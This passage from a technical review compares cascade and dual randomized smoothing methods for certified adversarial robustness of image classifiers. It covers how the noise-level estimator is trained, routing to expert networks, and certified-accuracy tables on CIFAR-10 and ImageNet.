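| Single, σ = 0.25 | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single, σ = 0.5 | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Single, σ = 1.0 | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Cascade | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 14.1% |

Compared with the single classifier at σ = 1.0, the cascade more than doubles natural accuracy and does no worse at large radii. In principle it can't do worse there, because any picture with a majority at σ = 1.0 keeps the radius from that stage. It also can't do better at radius 2.0, because the smaller noise levels can't certify a radius that large with 10,000 samples. The rise from 12.6% to 14.6% without fine-tuning therefore can't come from the cascade, so differences of about two percentage points in this table mean little.

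The single classifier with σ = 0.5, however, certifies about 11 points more than the fine-tuned cascade at radius 1.0 and about four points more at 1.5. Much of this gap probably comes from weak majorities at σ = 1.0.

A cascade also has more opportunities to make confident errors, where a wrong class gets a majority. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, a single classifier gave no class a majority on 43.8% of the pictures and gave a wrong class a majority on 7.6%. The cascade reduced the first figure to 5.0% but raised the second to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin attribute many confident errors to the denoiser, which can turn a very noisy picture into a convincing picture of something else, for instance when the background suggests another class.

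Their fine-tuning discourages this. If the network assigns two noisy copies of a training picture to the same wrong class, the training pushes its prediction for one of the copies away from that class. The training also moves the class probabilities towards the correct label for copies that the network classifies correctly or is unsure about. On CIFAR-10, the cascade's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 21.7% to 25.0%, and natural accuracy fell by about one point.

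When the cascade abstained on an image, Jeong and Shin also ran the ordinary classifier on that image without noise. With only 100 samples per stage, this gave 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the ordinary classifier's 85.2%. But with so few samples, an attack within the certified radius can make the cascade abstain, and the prediction then comes from the ordinary classifier, which is vulnerable to attack.

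### Certifying the choice of noise level

Dual Randomized Smoothing takes the other way out and proves that the neighbours use the same σ. Suppose that σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and that the classifier smoothed with this σ has the certified radius R_c at x. Then the answer cannot change within

R = min(R_σ, R_c).

Inside this ball, the classifier is the same as an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed σ, so the usual theorem applies. Most noisy copies land far outside the ball, where σ may differ, but this doesn't matter, because σ only sets how much noise the system adds to the input it was given. Sun and colleagues say that they avoided the limits found by Súkeník and colleagues by using the Lipschitz property instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But the half-space proof would also have worked, because those limits concern neighbours with a different σ, and this ball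 contains none.

It remains to prove that σ is constant near x. Choosing between 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 is a classification problem with three classes, so smoothing can certify the choice too. A network called the variance estimator looks at noisy copies of the picture and votes for one of the candidate noise levels. Its own noise level σ_e is the same for every input and at least as large as the largest candidate, so that R_σ does not have a lower ceiling than R_c. Certification has three steps:

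1. Run CERTIFY on the estimator with noise level σ_e and failure probability α/2. This gives a noise level σ_c and the radius R_σ.
2. Run CERTIFY on the classifier with noise level σ_c and failure probability α/2. This gives a class and the radius R_c.
3. Return the class with the smaller of the two radii, or abstain if either step abstained.

For example, let σ_e = 1.0. The estimator chooses σ = 0.5, and the lower bound on that choice's vote share is 0.80. The classifier then returns "dog", with a lower bound of 0.99 on its vote share. This gives R_σ = 0.84 and R_c = 1.16, so the system certifies "dog" to the smaller distance, 0.84. Beyond that, an attack might make the estimator choose another noise level, at which the classifier could return a different class.

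The radius comes from two votes, as in ACES. Their failure probabilities add up to α, and splitting α between them barely reduces the radius. Unlike the selector in ACES, which can send a picture to a core network that has no certificate, the estimator here always selects a noise level for a smoothed classifier, so every choice can produce a certificate.

### Training the estimator

Training the estimator requires knowing which σ suits each training picture. Sun and colleagues compute each picture's radius at every candidate σ with only 100 samples, and drop pictures with no positive radius at any candidate σ. Using 1,000 or 10,000 samples made little difference.

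A wrong choice matters much more for some pictures than for others. If a picture's radii at the three candidate noise levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, only the middle level is acceptable. For a second picture, with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, any of them is acceptable. Sun and colleagues therefore train with soft labels, which give each candidate a target probability proportional to e^R, where R is its radius. The targets are 14%, 71% and 14% for the first picture and 32%, 36% and 32% for the second.

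They also add Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty, which makes the estimator's votes agree more often and so enlarges R_σ. With the penalty, the estimator chooses the best σ less often, but its choice limits the radius of fewer pictures. Finally, they fine-tune the classifier on denoised pictures, using the noise level the estimator picks for each one. On CIFAR-10, they then train the estimator again.

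The whole process takes about 19.5 hours on one consumer graphics card for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, computing the radii of the training pictures alone took 42 hours on 128 such cards. Some of this computation may be avoidable, since an estimator trained on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures did almost as well.

### Routing among expert networks

The theorem allows a different base classifier at each noise level. σ is constant within the certified ball, so the network used for that σ is constant too. The estimator can therefore route each picture to a network trained for a single noise level. Such networks already exist, and adding a better one requires retraining only the estimator.

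Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one expert for σ = 0.25 and one for σ = 1.0. They first used the same untuned denoised classifier for both, then replaced it with a fine-tuned version at σ = 0.25 and, at σ = 1.0, with a network from their earlier work on the average certified radius. The combination improved with the better experts. Sun and colleagues suggest that a smoothed router could also choose between networks with deterministic certificates, but they have not tried it.

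Like the selector in ACES, the router cannot enlarge any expert's radius, and a hesitant router reduces it.

### Results against a single noise level and the cascade

Sun and colleagues compared their method with single classifiers that use Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoising, and with Jeong and Shin's cascade. All of them used 10,000 samples. On CIFAR-10, the candidates were 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0:

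| Classifier | Natural accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Single, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Dual | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 21.3% | 11.4% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
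| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% | 3.1% |

The fine-tuned dual classifier certifies more pictures than the cascade at every radius above zero, though its natural accuracy is six points lower. Its advantage at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 is 6.1, 5.7 and 3.4 percentage points, which the abstract gives as relative increases of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7%. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier, whereas the cascade uses a fine-tuned denoiser, but the comparison still looks fair because Jeong and Shin had found that the two kinds of fine-tuning help about equally.

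The dual classifier certifies more images than the cascade at middle radii because it can use a smaller σ on inputs where the cascade would accept a weak majority at σ = 1.0. However, a single classifier at σ = 0.5, without any fine-tuning, has higher natural accuracy than the dual classifier and certifies more images at every listed radius up to 1.25. The dual classifier certifies more only from radius 1.5.

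On ImageNet, the candidates were 0.5 and 1.0:

| Classifier | Natural accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Single, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

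The pattern is similar, with one important difference. The dual classifier leads the cascade by 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 points at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but at 2.0 it trails by 8.2. To certify a radius of 2.0, the estimator has to choose σ = 1.0 on at least 97.7% of its noisy copies, and the class needs the same share of the classifier's votes. The cascade needs only the class votes, because it always starts at σ = 1.0. (All the ImageNet figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test pictures and a standard error of about two points, so the lead at 1.5 could be due to chance.)

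The single classifier at σ = 0.5 outperforms the dual one at every listed radius up to 1.5, so the abstract's claim that the method performs well at small and large radii, "unattainable with global noise variance", needs qualifying. No single σ in these tables gives both 74% natural accuracy and certificates at radius 2.0, as the dual classifier does, but the cascade also gives both and certifies more inputs at that radius. The dual classifier best suits someone who mainly expects attacks of up to about 1.5, wants some protection beyond that, and can accept scoring a few points below the σ = 0.5 classifier to get it.

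The extra computation is moderate. On one graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 picture takes 14.07 seconds with a single σ and 22.58 seconds with the dual classifier. The cascade takes 20.21 seconds on average, ranging from 14.07 to 42.21 seconds per picture depending on how many stages it runs.

The set of candidates turns out to matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues trained estimators for several sets on CIFAR-10, all with the same untuned classifier:

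| Noise levels | Natural accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 0.25, 0.5 | 78.4% | 48.4% | 25.9% | 11.6% | 0% |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 66.4% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 7.0% | 3.0% |

When the only candidates are σ = 0.25 and 0.5, natural accuracy is five points higher than with σ = 0.5 alone, and certified accuracy is at most 2.7 points lower at the radii shown. Adding σ = 1.0 lowers natural accuracy by ten points and adds 3.5% to certified accuracy at radius 2.0. One likely reason is that the estimator's own noise rises with the largest candidate, so it has to use copies that are twice as noisy, even for pictures that need little noise. If it cannot reach a majority, the whole system abstains.
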